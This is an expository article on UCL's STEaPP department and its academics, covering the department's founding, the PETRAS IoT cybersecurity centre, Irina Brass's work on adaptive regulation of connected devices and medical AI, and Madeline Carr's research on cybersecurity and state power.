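# UCL STEaPP academics and their work on technology and AI governance

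## The department and the senior figures who shaped it

University College London (UCL) founded its Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP) in 2013. The department belongs to the engineering faculty, and its staff study how governments use technical knowledge and make rules for new technologies. EU Science Diplomacy lists digital technology, cities and infrastructure, energy, and scientific advice to governments among the department's research areas. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) grew partly out of older research on connected devices and cybersecurity. The senior figures made their names in engineering, government service and innovation policy before the department took up AI, and they have written little about it.

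### How the department began

Researchers at SPRU, the science and technology policy research unit at the University of Sussex, bid to move to UCL as a group, according to Research Professional News' *UCL to set up science policy department* (2013). After months of negotiation, UCL decided to build its own department instead of taking on SPRU's core faculty of around 30. Anthony Finkelstein, then dean of engineering, planned to hire up to 20 academics, with a total budget of about £5 million a year. The new department would absorb UCL's small Centre for Engineering Policy, while the Department of Science and Technology Studies would stay independent.

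One reason Finkelstein gave was that UCL is close to the civil service, Parliament and the courts. The timing was also convenient. The department would open a month before the census date for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, so UCL could claim credit for the past work of anyone it hired by then. Finkelstein denied that this was the whole motive, and pointed out that a new department would struggle to show past impact. UCL STEaPP reports a "world-leading" result in the next assessment, in 2021, but it submitted jointly with the Department of Security and Crime Science, so the rating is not for STEaPP's work alone.

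Jason Blackstock became the first head. He had worked in research physics, Silicon Valley technology development and public policy before he came to UCL in 2013 to help set up the department, according to XPRIZE's *Jason Blackstock*. His post was in science and global affairs, and he is not known for work on AI. He created the department with Brian Collins, a former government adviser who ran the Centre for Engineering Policy.

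Collins and Blackstock set out their reasoning in *Decision time*, an article they wrote for The Engineer shortly before the launch. They wrote that engineering shapes most people's lives, and that public bodies increasingly ask engineers to contribute to decisions with large public consequences, or even to make them. Yet they saw no familiar body of wisdom about how engineers should take part. They distinguished between how engineering expertise enters public decisions now and how it ought to. The first is a factual question, and its answer varies by place and topic. The second is harder because people with different values will disagree even about a narrow case.

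They proposed to fix this by training engineers and scientists alongside policymakers. Each group would follow its own stream of the graduate courses, with the two streams running in tandem and students working on real policy projects. A linked institute would bring officials and researchers together at every stage of a policy, from the first idea to implementation. McCarthy (2013), in *Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy*, described the aim as getting scientists, engineers and decision makers to speak the same language.

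Much of the founding proposal consisted of questions, and it contained no evidence that joint training improves policy, but it did set what the department would study. Collins and Blackstock wanted the research to centre on how technical expertise reaches public decisions, whatever the technology. That helps to explain why academics who joined later have worked more on regulation, forecasting and institutions than on designing the technologies.

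### The people

Eleven past and present academics stand out for their work on technology policy or for leading the department. Posts listed without a year are the last known and may have changed. The titles for Petersen and Steenmans come from *University College London*, an undated membership list kept by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy.

| Person | Field | Post at STEaPP | Present or last known post |
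| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Blackstock | Science and global affairs | Head of department from 2013 | No longer head |
| Brian Collins | Engineering policy, infrastructure | Professor; at UCL from 2011 | Professor of Engineering Policy |
| Jeremy Watson | Engineering systems | Professor; director of PETRAS, 2016–2024 | Emeritus professor, UCL (2025) |
| Joanna Chataway | Innovation policy | Head of department | Head of department |
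| Irina Brass | Regulation of new technologies | Associate professor | Associate professor, STEaPP |
| Madeline Carr | International relations, cybersecurity | Associate professor (2019) | UCL Computer Science |
| Leonie Tanczer | Technology-facilitated abuse | Lecturer | UCL Computer Science |
| Geoff Mulgan | Public policy, collective intelligence | Professor from 2020 | Professor, STEaPP |
| Arthur Petersen | Uncertainty in science advice | Professor from 2014 | Professor of Science, Technology and Public Policy |
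| Ine Steenmans | Foresight | Associate professor | Associate Professor, Futures, Analysis and Policy |
| Kevin Fong | Medicine, public engagement | Professor | Professor, STEaPP |

### Devices, standards and regulations

Much of the department's work on digital technology began with the Internet of Things (IoT). The IoT consists of physical objects that contain computers and connect to a network, "everything from heart pacemakers to fridges", in the words of Imperial College London's *New £24 million Internet of Things research*. These objects collect data about the people near them, and many can also do things such as unlock a door or change a dose. A security flaw can therefore cause physical harm as well as leak information.

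Gideon Ogunniye, a research fellow at STEaPP, has sat on a committee for Internet of Things standards at BSI, the British standards body. Committees of manufacturers, researchers, users and officials usually draft such standards, which are agreed written specifications for products or processes.

A regulation is a binding rule that a public authority makes and enforces. A standard for video doorbells might, for example, rule out shipping every unit with the same password. A manufacturer that ignores the standard risks only its reputation and some customers, but it faces a penalty if a regulation contains the same requirement. Often a law sets a general duty ("the device must be secure") and leaves the technical detail to a standard. A contract can also make a standard binding, for instance when a hospital agrees to buy only equipment that meets it.

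### Brian Collins

Collins worked in signals intelligence before moving into public policy. He spent 1973 to 1985 in military signals and radar research, and was director of science and technology at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, from 1987 to 1991. He then ran information technology for the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, and for the law firm Clifford Chance, before becoming a professor at Cranfield University. These dates come from the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Brian Collins*.

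While at Cranfield, Collins took part in a project on cyber trust and crime prevention, run in the early 2000s by Foresight, a UK government programme that examines long-term questions. He and Robin Mansell, a communications scholar at the London School of Economics, edited the resulting book, *Trust and Crime in Information Societies* (2005), which collects reviews of research from computing and the social sciences. The subject needs both because many of its problems are trade-offs that engineers cannot settle alone. For example, a network that identifies every user makes some crimes harder to commit, but it also makes everyone easier to watch. One of the reviews covers trust in software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. This is about as close as Collins's best-known work comes to AI, on which he has published little.

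Collins was chief scientific adviser to the Department for Transport from 2006 to 2011, and held the same post at the business department from 2009 to 2011. A chief scientific adviser is a senior expert inside a ministry who checks that officials use sound evidence, including when deciding what to spend money on. He did the transport job part-time at first, alongside his chair. In *Foresight brings clarity to the future*, an article from those years, Collins described the job as ranging from a child's trip to the doctor for an inoculation to the hubs that link different modes of transport. He also sat on the cross-government council of advisers, whose work included national infrastructure, extreme events and cybersecurity.

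Infrastructure became his main subject at UCL, where he arrived in August 2011. According to the University of Birmingham's *Brian Collins*, he led the International Centre for Infrastructure Futures, which two research councils funded, and chaired an expert group on engineering and interdependency for Infrastructure UK, a body linked to the Treasury. Interdependency matters because a planner who assesses each system separately will miss failures that pass from one to the next. Railway signals, for example, need electricity, the grid needs a communications network to control it, and that network needs electricity.

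Digital controls strengthen the case for treating infrastructure as one system. When software runs railway signals and electrical substations, a software fault or attack becomes a fault in the railway or the grid, and several networks may use the same component. Treating them as one system is difficult because separate ministries, regulators and companies own the parts, and each has good reason to protect its own budget and responsibilities. Collins's posts put him in a position to argue for this approach, but it is much harder to establish how far they changed any particular investment.

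### Jeremy Watson and PETRAS

Jeremy Watson, whose career overlapped with Collins's, was global research director at the engineering firm Arup and, from November 2009 to November 2012, chief scientific adviser to the department responsible for communities and local government, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Professor Jeremy Watson*. At UCL he became professor of engineering systems, a field that studies large technical systems together with the people and organisations that build, run and use them. He has also applied this approach outside computing. In the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Systems Approach to Net Zero* (2021), he discussed decarbonising buildings alongside government action and priorities.

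His largest project was PETRAS, a UCL-led research centre on IoT cybersecurity that spans many universities. The name stands for privacy, ethics, trust, reliability, acceptability and security. PETRAS grew out of a 2014 government review. CREST's *PETRAS cyber security of the internet of things* summarises the review's conclusion that Britain would gain the economic benefits of the IoT only if the devices were secure and trustworthy, and that security must not block technical and business development. The reviewers also found a shortage of people who could consider the technical and social sides of cybersecurity together. The government responded with a £40 million programme, part of which paid for PETRAS.

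The centre opened in January 2016, led by UCL with eight other universities: Imperial College London, Oxford, Warwick, Lancaster, Southampton, Surrey, Edinburgh and Cardiff (Oxford Internet Institute, *New Internet of Things Research Hub announced*, 2016). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, gave £9.8 million. Companies, charities and public bodies pledged another £9.7 million, and the universities pledged just over £4 million. Lancaster University (2016) put the total at £24 million over three years.

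About 20 initial projects followed. Some were close to ordinary security engineering, such as protecting small low-power chips or cars that communicate with one another. Others were about what makes patients trust a connected medical device, or how different countries manage threats from the IoT. One group planned experiments and focus groups at London's Olympic Park to find out where people draw the line between personalisation and privacy. Irina Brass, Madeline Carr and Leonie Tanczer all did part of their work on connected devices under PETRAS.

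A second phase ran from January 2019 to September 2023. EPSRC awarded it £13.85 million as part of a wider programme that Watson helped to develop on security at the edges of the internet. Twelve universities took part at the start, rising to 22 by PETRAS's count, or 23 according to *Ensuring the Security of Digital Technologies at the Periphery (SDTaP)* by UKRI, the national funding body. They worked with more than 120 partners from industry and government. PETRAS distributed over £9 million of its funding through further calls.

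PETRAS's *We Are Connected* (2024) also gives a figure of £24 million, but for seven years. The match with the 2016 total looks like a coincidence. The later figure is close to the sum of the two EPSRC grants, £23.65 million, whereas the 2016 total covered only the first phase and included contributions from partners and universities. Adding the two figures would count the first grant twice.

PETRAS added AI to its stated aims in its second phase. The centre planned to study what happens when machine learning moves from central data centres to devices and local networks, known as edge computing. For example, a camera might recognise faces itself, without sending the pictures elsewhere. This can protect privacy, but it also leaves the model on a cheap device that an intruder may be able to reach and that its owner may never update. PETRAS therefore set out to study AI as a component of other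 products, rather than the general-purpose systems that now dominate AI policy.

The results of the £24 million investment are only partly clear. At the 2019 launch, Watson predicted productivity improvements and cost savings in healthcare, transport and construction, as quoted in Imperial College London's press release *UK launches National Centre of Excellence for IoT Systems Cybersecurity* (2019). Such gains are very hard to trace to one research centre. The case for the centre's influence on policy is stronger. UKRI credits PETRAS with feeding into the government's Secure by Design guidance for connected devices, which then informed international standards. However, UKRI funded the centre, so it has an interest in the claim, and it does not specify how much of the guidance came from PETRAS.

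Watson has also written about the centre as a model for organising research. Ogunniye, Hana and Watson (2024), in *PETRAS*, present it as a socio-technical framework, meaning one that treats a device's engineering and its social setting as parts of the same design problem. On this view, researchers should involve lawyers and sociologists while developing a technology, rather than asking them afterwards how to make people accept it. The paper is useful on how the centre worked, but limited as an assessment because Watson directed PETRAS and Ogunniye worked there.

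Watson's most direct work on AI concerns the conduct of research. He belongs to the UK Committee on Research Integrity. In a short paper on generative AI, *How might AI affect Research Integrity*, he and two fellow members start from five principles that British universities already accept: honesty, transparency, rigour, accountability, and care and respect (Gilmore, Matheson and Watson, 2024). They see no need for a separate code for AI. Their common theme is transparency, which they expect to be difficult to put into practice at every stage of research. The paper is guidance for scientists and does not address how governments should regulate AI companies. Watson was still on the committee, as an emeritus professor, when it published its annual statement (UK Committee on Research Integrity, 2025).

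### Joanna Chataway

Joanna Chataway, a later head of STEaPP, had been deputy director of SPRU, the Sussex unit that UCL declined to take over in 2013. Before that she directed a research group on innovation, health and science at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and was professor of biotechnology and development at the Open University. *Joanna Chataway*, a profile from SASE, a scholarly society for socio-economics, describes her as head of the department, working on new ways to research and teach science policy and science advice. The profile is undated, so it does not show who holds the post at the end of 2026.

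Collins and Watson mostly studied how to make complicated systems work safely. Chataway's field, innovation policy, is about which technologies a society develops and who benefits. *Inclusive innovation* (2014), which she wrote with Rebecca Hanlin and Raphael Kaplinsky, argues that much of twentieth-century innovation left poor people out. Firms designed products for richer consumers, and new production methods tended to need a lot of capital and good infrastructure, which poor producers lacked. If so, a government that only tries to increase the amount of innovation may widen the gap between rich and poor. It also has to influence the direction of innovation, for example by supporting products that poor households can afford or methods that small producers can use.

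Chataway and her co-authors doubted the usual objection that growth will spread the benefits in time, because the pattern of exclusion had lasted too long to be a passing stage. Their paper proposes a policy framework but doesn't test it, so it doesn't answer the other usual objection, that officials are bad at choosing directions. The question of direction applies readily to AI, but Chataway has published little on AI herself.

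## Adaptive regulation and standards: Irina Brass on connected devices and medical AI

Irina Brass studies how governments can regulate technology that keeps changing after they write the rules. Her doctorate at the London School of Economics examined how standards organisations shape radio spectrum policy. She then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in the PETRAS team on standards and policy, and later became an associate professor at STEaPP. According to her European University Institute profile, *Irina Brass*, she chaired BSI's technical committee on the Internet of Things from 2017 to 2021, and in 2020 she joined a committee that advises BSI's board. Those posts gave her close contact with the people who write standards, but they also mean that she is not a neutral judge of whether standards are the right tool.

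### Insecure devices and competing standards

Brass's early work on connected devices started from a market failure. In *Regulating IoT*, in the summer of 2017, Brass, Tanczer and colleagues argued that manufacturers have little financial reason to secure devices, because security raises their cost and can shorten their battery life. A year earlier, attackers had exploited poor security to take over devices around the world by guessing factory-set passwords. They then used the devices to flood two internet companies, OVH and Dyn, with traffic until their services failed.

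European and American governments had mostly responded with principles such as "security by design", which meant that manufacturers should build in protection from the start. Brass and her co-authors thought these principles were hard to apply because there were so many standards, from encryption inside a device to risk management across a whole company, and each industry was developing its own. Compliance was also voluntary. The article proposed that governments act as coordinators, and did not call for a strict law. Governments could train small companies that struggle to pay for security, make it simpler for companies and public agencies to share information, and encourage assurance schemes that would help insurers price the risk.

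In *Standardising a Moving Target*, Brass, Tanczer and colleagues (2018) reviewed the main security standards and guidelines in Britain, the EU and the US, and ran a workshop and an online survey. Respondents' most common reason for using a standard was to make products work together (22.9% of answers), ahead of complying with regulations (18.3%). Only 26 people or organisations responded, so the order could easily have been different.

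The review of documents is better evidence. Industry associations had produced most of the standards in circulation. These were de facto standards, which get their authority from the companies that adopt them rather than from a recognised standards body. The standards overlapped on some basics, but the associations disagreed about how security relates to safety and trust, and they ran rival testing and certification schemes. Brass and colleagues found little information on how many companies had adopted any given standard, which made it difficult to tell whether the standards worked.

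### Adaptive governance

Brass returned to this lack of information with a new co-author, Jesse Sowell, in *Adaptive governance for the Internet of Things* (2021). The paper starts from two harms that insecure devices cause, one to the consumers who own them and the other to the infrastructure of the internet. The Internet Society's *Internet of Things (IoT)* (2018) uses the terms "inward" and "outward" security for the same distinction. Inward security fails when a stranger watches a family through its own camera, and outward security fails when the stranger adds that camera to a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that attack other people's systems. The owner may never notice the botnet, because the camera still works.

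Security engineers already know some of these risks, but others appear only as more people buy devices and connect them in new ways, so legislators cannot list them all in advance. Brass and Sowell argue that recent rules had begun to deal with insecure devices but lacked the feedback regulators need to keep up. The engineers who manage the internet's security from day to day have the best information. Brass and Sowell call them epistemic communities, a term for groups of practitioners who share expertise. These engineers see new attacks early and have ways to contain them, but they cannot impose duties on manufacturers as regulators can, and regulators often learn about new attacks late.

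The model combines the two. A central regulator assesses the risks and sets requirements, as it would for any other hazardous product, while the engineers continue to detect and contain attacks. The engineers' operational knowledge reaches the regulator through what Brass and Sowell call a knowledge-sharing interface, and the regulator uses it to revise the requirements. Planning is an important part of the model. Regulators often revise rules after a scandal, whereas planned adaptive regulation means deciding at the outset how to collect evidence and act on it.

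Suppose a company sells a home camera in 2025. Each unit has its own password, and the camera meets every rule in force. In 2028 someone finds a flaw in a software component that dozens of other brands also use, and attackers start adding the cameras to a botnet. Network operators notice the strange traffic first and can block some of it, but they cannot make anyone repair the cameras. If the rules covered only the camera's condition on the day of sale, the manufacturer would have broken none of them, and the regulator might not hear about the problem. In an adaptive system, the operators would report the affected models to the regulator, which could press the manufacturers for an update. If the same component kept causing trouble, the regulator could change the requirements for every new camera. The operators' traffic data would then show whether the change had worked.

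Adaptive governance concerns how rules change over time, and it is compatible with a strict law and large fines. It differs from light-touch regulation, in which the state imposes few requirements and relies on guidance, and from self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules. Brass and Sowell say they do not focus on the choice of regulatory instrument. By their standard, a voluntary code would fail if nobody collected evidence on whether it worked.

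The proposal has drawbacks. Operators may not want to hand over data about their customers, and manufacturers will find it harder to plan if requirements change often. Each revision also gives companies another chance to lobby. A regulator therefore has to choose how often to revise the rules, and a rule about software components may need revising much more often than a rule about passwords.

### From a voluntary code to a law

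British policy on connected devices partly followed the same reasoning. The UK government's *Secure by Design* report, published in March 2018, named the same two harms. It also explained that manufacturers underinvest in security because they do not immediately bear the cost of an attack launched through their devices, and because buyers struggle to tell a secure product from an insecure one. The report contained a draft code of practice with 13 guidelines. Ministers said they would prefer the market to solve the problem, but would make the guidelines compulsory if it did not do so quickly.

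STEaPP academics contributed to this. The government wrote that it had "drawn extensively" on PETRAS, and alongside the report it published a review it had commissioned from the centre, *Summary literature review of industry recommendations and international developments on IoT security*. Brass, Tanczer, Carr and Blackstock were among its seven authors. The review lists security measures that appeared in at least two of the reports it covered, including a ban on default passwords, secure software updates and a process for reporting vulnerabilities. These three measures are the subjects of the code's top three guidelines.

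The academics reviewed measures that industry and international bodies already recommended, but they did not write the code. In *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*, the person who drafted the code describes writing it with the government department and with input from the National Cyber Security Centre and others. *Trends in Security Information*, from the Dutch security network Security Delta, presents the code as based on PETRAS recommendations, a stronger claim than the government's own. The review did not press for legislation. It reported that industry wanted self-regulation, while independent researchers such as Bruce Schneier often wanted binding rules, and it suggested that Britain could lead internationally because of its experience with "market-driven, self-regulatory approaches".

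The final code, published in October 2018, was voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, then developed a standard on the same subject, and British law now refers to its June 2020 version. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. These requirements come from the code's top three principles, according to the UK government's *Regulations* guidance. Manufacturers may not use universal default or easily guessable passwords. They must publish a way to report security problems and state how long they will provide security updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, according to Lewis Silkin's *New UK product security requirements from April 2024* (2023).

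The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations 2023 require a manufacturer to publish how long it will provide security updates and prohibit it from shortening that period afterwards, but they set no minimum length. If the manufacturer of the camera described earlier had promised updates only until 2027, the regulations would not oblige it to fix a flaw found in 2028.

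The regulations are adaptive in one respect, because ministers must review them and publish a report by April 2029, and then at least every five years. Ministers have already amended them, for example to exempt some vehicles and to accept Japanese and Singaporean security labels as proof of compliance. But software can change a lot in five years, and the regulations create no standing channel between network operators and the regulator. The contact point they require for reporting security problems is with the manufacturer.

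Critics of this kind of law argue that governments should wait. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues in its *Policy study* that security standards should "develop spontaneously" before any government intervenes. Britain waited several years while publicly threatening legislation, and ministers still decided that they needed a law. That does not prove the law works better, since good data on device security is scarce both before and after it. The stronger reply is that insecure devices can harm people other than their owners. Buyers might eventually learn to pay for a camera that protects their own homes, perhaps with the help of security labels, on which PETRAS also reviewed the evidence for the government. But they have much less reason to pay extra to protect a stranger's website, however long the market has to develop.

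The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *The Resilience Approach to Cybersecurity Policy in the Internet of Things Ecosystem* makes a better objection, that uniform top-down rules will fall behind because the technology keeps changing. Brass and Sowell share this premise but conclude that governments should plan to revise the rules, whereas the Center prefers that legislation not interfere. The objection has force against a detailed technical law but little against a ban on selling thousands of cameras with the same password, because sharing a password is unlikely ever to become good practice.

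### Machine learning in public administration

Brass's first substantial work on AI was about how governments use it. In *Administration by Algorithm?* (2019), Michael Veale and Brass described how officials, who had long analysed public bodies' records to inform general policy, were now using them to train models that help with day-to-day decisions about particular cases. Veale had listed STEaPP as his department in a 2016 discussion paper, *Connecting diverse public sector values with the procurement of machine learning systems*, and was in UCL's Faculty of Laws by 2019.

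Some of these systems automate a task, while others give an official a score or a prediction to consider. Veale and Brass traced the consequences at three levels of government. National governments were setting strategies, creating new coordinating bodies and giving people new rights over automated decisions. Mid-level managers had to turn those strategies into working services. "Street-level" officials, who deal directly with the public, had to decide what to do with a model's output.

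For example, a model might help decide which families a social worker visits. With a low threshold for visits, social workers will see many families who have done nothing wrong, and with a high one they will miss some children in danger. Choosing the threshold is a political decision, but it can look like a technical setting, and a contractor may make it before any official has thought about it. Veale and Brass were concerned that governments lacked the skills and processes to handle such choices. They point out that adopting machine learning changes who exercises discretion, though their chapter does not measure how often this problem occurs.

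### Medical software that changes after approval

Brass's work on medical devices combines her work on standards with her work on AI. Software as a medical device is software that performs a medical function in its own right, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke in a brain scan. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, treats most AI with a medical purpose as a device under regulations that date from 2002, according to its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*. The consumer law on connected products excludes medical devices, so the gaps in medical regulation have to be fixed separately.

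Traditional approval works well for products that stay the same. If a hip implant passes its tests, the thousandth copy should behave like the first. But software changes whenever the manufacturer fixes a security flaw or retrains a model on new data. After retraining, the error rates in the approval file describe an older model. Requiring full approval for every change would delay urgent security fixes, but with no further review, the device on the market could become very different from the one the regulator examined. Even a model that stays fixed can become less accurate when a hospital buys a different scanner or treats different patients.

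*First Do No Harm*, a study of South African law, makes the same criticism of single-stage approval and describes an alternative from the US Food and Drug Administration, in which the manufacturer submits a plan for the changes it expects to make. This is close to planned adaptive regulation because the regulator and manufacturer agree on a procedure for changes before they happen, though it helps less with unexpected changes.

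Brass led the REG-MEDTECH project on these problems from October 2021 to March 2023, with the research fellow Andrew Mkwashi. PETRAS funded it and BSI was a partner. PETRAS's *REG-MEDTECH* summary describes a literature review, a review of existing and planned standards, 14 interviews, and a roundtable of about 45 people in April 2022, held with BSI and the MHRA. Clinicians and others from health facilities were the largest group of participants. The tally includes only three people from device manufacturers, all at the roundtable, although UCL's press release quotes a manufacturer from an interview. The sample is good enough to identify problems but too small to show how common they are.

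The researchers found that standards were falling behind both the technology and the new regulations that depended on them. They also found that responsibility was unclear. If a diagnostic model makes a mistake after an update, the fault could lie with the software developer, the device manufacturer or the clinician who relied on it. Changes to a device could also affect its risk class, which determines how strictly a regulator examines it. Insecure old hospital equipment was another problem, because secure new devices may have to connect to it.

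The most specific gap concerned controls on the quality and integrity of data for AI devices, which were "largely missing" from standards and regulatory guidelines, according to UCL's (2022) summary of the project's white paper. A manufacturer at the roundtable said that an algorithm's integrity depends on diverse clinical data, and that standards did not capture this. For example, a company can follow a documented process for developing software and still train a skin cancer model on too few pictures of dark skin. The model may then perform well on average but fail patients with dark skin. To catch this, a standard would have to cover who is represented in the training and test data, as well as how the company writes its code.

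BSI's partnership gave the project a route into standards work. But a standards body benefits from a finding that more standards are necessary, which is a reason for some caution about it. The finding is plausible for data quality, at least, without relying on BSI's judgement.

### The regulator's response by 2026

The MHRA has since used a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, to work directly with developers and test how current regulation applies to their products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026. In its *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, the agency accepts that frameworks for traditional medical technologies "were not built to answer" some of the questions that AI raises. The sandbox gives the regulator evidence from real products before it changes the rules for everyone, which is a modest version of the feedback that Brass and Sowell wanted.

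The MHRA also set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026, and 73% of respondents did not think the current framework was sufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). Respondents to such calls are not a representative sample, and some disagreed strongly with the majority. ABHI (2026), which represents health technology companies, said that existing device law "remains sufficient for AI at this point" and favoured improving how it works in practice.

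The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It proposed a staged rollout for new AI tools, continuous monitoring once they are in use, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* adds that the public should have access to safety information. The government was to respond separately. The recommendations fit Brass's argument well, but that is not evidence that she influenced them, because American regulators had proposed oversight across a product's whole life years earlier and the MHRA had its own experience from the sandbox.

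### Who writes the standards

Relying on standards creates a risk that large companies will dominate the committees that write them. They can pay staff to attend meetings for years, and they hold much of the technical data. Patient groups and small companies usually have neither advantage. If a law requires an AI device to be "accurate" and leaves the detail to a standard, the committee effectively decides how many errors patients must accept.

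Brass's own research supports the worry, since her group found that industry associations had written most of the early standards for connected devices. Formal standards bodies try to prevent this by seeking consensus among different interests, but that takes time. A report for BSI by four STEaPP master's students concluded that the formal process could not keep pace with disruptive technologies. Speeding it up is risky because outsiders would have less time to object. *Navigating and Informing the IoT Standards Landscape*, a guide by Brass, Pothong and Hasham, helps small companies find their way through the standards, but it does not pay for anyone's time on a committee.

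A better safeguard is to keep the essential decision in the law. Britain's product security regulations state the password requirement themselves and treat compliance with the ETSI standard as one way to meet it. A weak standard would therefore not remove the manufacturer's duty unless ministers chose to accept it. This is harder for medical AI, because no short legal rule can specify how diverse a training set must be for every disease. In March 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament proposed delaying the AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices until August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late, as Browne Jacobson's *EU AI Act application for high-risk AI medical devices delayed* (2026) explains. Standards committees can affect when a law applies as well as what it requires. A regulator that relies on them therefore needs enough expertise of its own to reject a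 poor standard or to act before a good one is ready.

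## State power and technology-facilitated abuse: Madeline Carr and Leonie Tanczer

Any policy on secure technology involves choosing whose security to protect. Madeline Carr and Leonie Tanczer, who worked on connected devices with Brass at STEaPP, approached this choice very differently. Carr, an international relations scholar, studies states and the companies they depend on. Tanczer studies people whose attacker is a partner, former partner or relative, with whom they may share a home and a password.

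### The internet and American power

Carr's *US Power and the Internet in International Relations* (2016) starts from the idea that the states that have gained most from the internet are also the most exposed to attacks through it, which Barack Obama called "the great irony of our Information Age". Carr was at Aberystwyth University when the book came out, a year before she joined UCL.

Carr asks what politicians wanted from the internet and how their wishes shaped it. Scholars had mostly argued about whether the internet makes states stronger or weaker. Some treated it as one more source of military and economic strength, which would favour countries that were already powerful. Others expected it to weaken governments, because protesters, companies and criminals could use it too. After the 2011 uprisings in the Middle East, for example, some writers credited social media with helping the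 protesters, while others pointed out that the regimes had used the same tools to track them. Carr thinks both camps wrongly assume that the technology has the same effect everywhere.

Carr's method comes from the social construction of technology, an approach that explains a technology's form and rules by the interests and expectations of the groups around it. She borrows two concepts from it. A "reverse salient" is a problem that people think is holding a technology back. A "relevant social group" is a set of people with similar needs, and the researcher asks which group's needs determined what was fixed. Carr illustrates this with the sociologist Wiebe Bijker's history of the bicycle. Early bicycles had no chain guard, and nobody minded while the riders were men in trousers. When women began to ride, their long skirts caught in the chain, so people came to see the bare chain as a fault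 and added guards.

Carr applied these concepts to about 25 years of congressional hearings, speeches, policy papers and bills, and to a few interviews. She chose three issues that American politicians had consistently linked to national power: cybersecurity, control of the internet's domain names, and network neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. She found that politicians held several ideas of power at once, which could lead to conflicting policies. For instance, a measure that makes networks more secure may damage civil liberties, and one that helps online business may make networks less secure. When these conflicted, politicians had to decide which kind of power mattered more.

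Hearings are good evidence for this because members of Congress question witnesses without a script. But a committee can pick a biased list of witnesses, and politicians use hearings to perform for voters. The method is better suited to explaining why a government chose a policy than to judging whether the policy worked. It is also unclear how well the findings apply to other countries. The United States funded the early internet and then privatised it, so its politicians could shape the technology in ways that most governments cannot.

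### Private companies and national security

Carr (2016) published *Public–private partnerships in national cyber-security strategies* in the same year, also before she joined STEaPP. In it, she asked whose security governments had in mind. She examined the strategies of 17 countries, concentrating on the US and the UK, where officials had called partnership with private companies the "cornerstone" or "hub" of their policy. These strategies aimed to protect citizens, businesses and the internet itself, as if these aims never conflicted. Carr pointed out that citizens may also need protection from the state, as some concluded when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance programmes in 2013. She added that if the aim is to protect businesses, taxpayers could ask whether they are subsidising them.

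Her main criticism concerns critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Private companies owned about 85% of it in the US by the start of the century, and a company has a commercial reason to pay for security only if it costs less than the losses it prevents for the company. Suppose a £5 million upgrade would prevent a blackout costing an electricity company £2 million and everyone else £30 million. The company would lose money on the upgrade, but the country would be much better off. Governments expected companies to pay for this extra security anyway, while companies thought that defending against terrorists and hostile states was the government's job, as one witness told Congress.

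In practice the partnership consisted largely of sharing information, and Carr found obstacles on both sides. A company may not know at first whether it faces an attack or a technical fault, and it may not want competitors to hear about a weakness. Private security firms make money by selling such information. Officials cannot show classified warnings to people without clearance, and an engineer with clearance may be unable to act on a warning without revealing it. People in private companies told Carr that they shared more with colleagues they knew well, but high staff turnover makes such relationships hard to build. Her interviews were informal and anonymous, so she used them only to support what she found in documents.

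Carr concluded that a partnership needs either shared interests or rules, and that this one had too little of both. She did not argue that regulation was necessarily the answer. Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Manuel Suter had proposed that companies organise themselves in networks, which the government would coordinate and motivate. Carr objected on grounds of accountability. Voters can punish a minister for a blackout, but not a network of companies. This is a serious problem for a power grid, because a failure harms people who had no say in how much the company spent on security. It matters less where a company bears most of the losses from its own failures. Carr has since led a £1 million project on how company boards make decisions about cyber risk, according to the World Economic Forum's *Madeline Carr*.

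### What cybersecurity could learn from climate policy

At STEaPP, Carr studied how officials get technical advice. She and Alex Chung found that British policymakers struggled to find and assess relevant evidence on cybersecurity, partly because so many departments handle some of the work. They worked with government agencies to make an online map of who does what, with about 2,400 data points, and published it in May 2019. This account comes from *Digital technologies for societal security*, a case study that University College London submitted to the national research assessment.

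In *Internet of Things, cybersecurity and governing wicked problems*, Carr and Lesniewska (2020) found a similar gap between engineers and diplomats. Feja Lesniewska worked with Carr on the PETRAS research behind the article. UKRI's *International Cooperation on Cyber Security for Critical Information Infrastructure Protection* lists the article under a grant that Carr led from Cardiff University, but she was at UCL by the time it was published.

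Between 2016 and 2019 the researchers attended international meetings, interviewed diplomats and officials, and ran five workshops for policymakers and the engineers who respond to cyberattacks. They worried that an attack on connected devices could cause harm on a large scale, for example by making every black cab in London lose its steering at once. Yet the United Nations expert group that negotiates norms for state behaviour online had hardly discussed these devices. Only three written submissions mentioned them, one as a low priority. An expert from a technologically advanced country thought a related question about data was too complex for the group. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum, engineers and policymakers could spend a week in the same venue and rarely meet.

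Carr and Lesniewska wanted the governance of connected devices to adopt something similar to existing climate arrangements. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) collects peer-reviewed research and gives all sides in climate negotiations a common body of evidence. The 2015 Paris Agreement also made room for cities, companies and whole industries to set their own targets. No existing organisation was obviously suited to the role, so they suggested a UN technology adviser as a possible first step. Geoff Mulgan later helped to propose a related body for AI.

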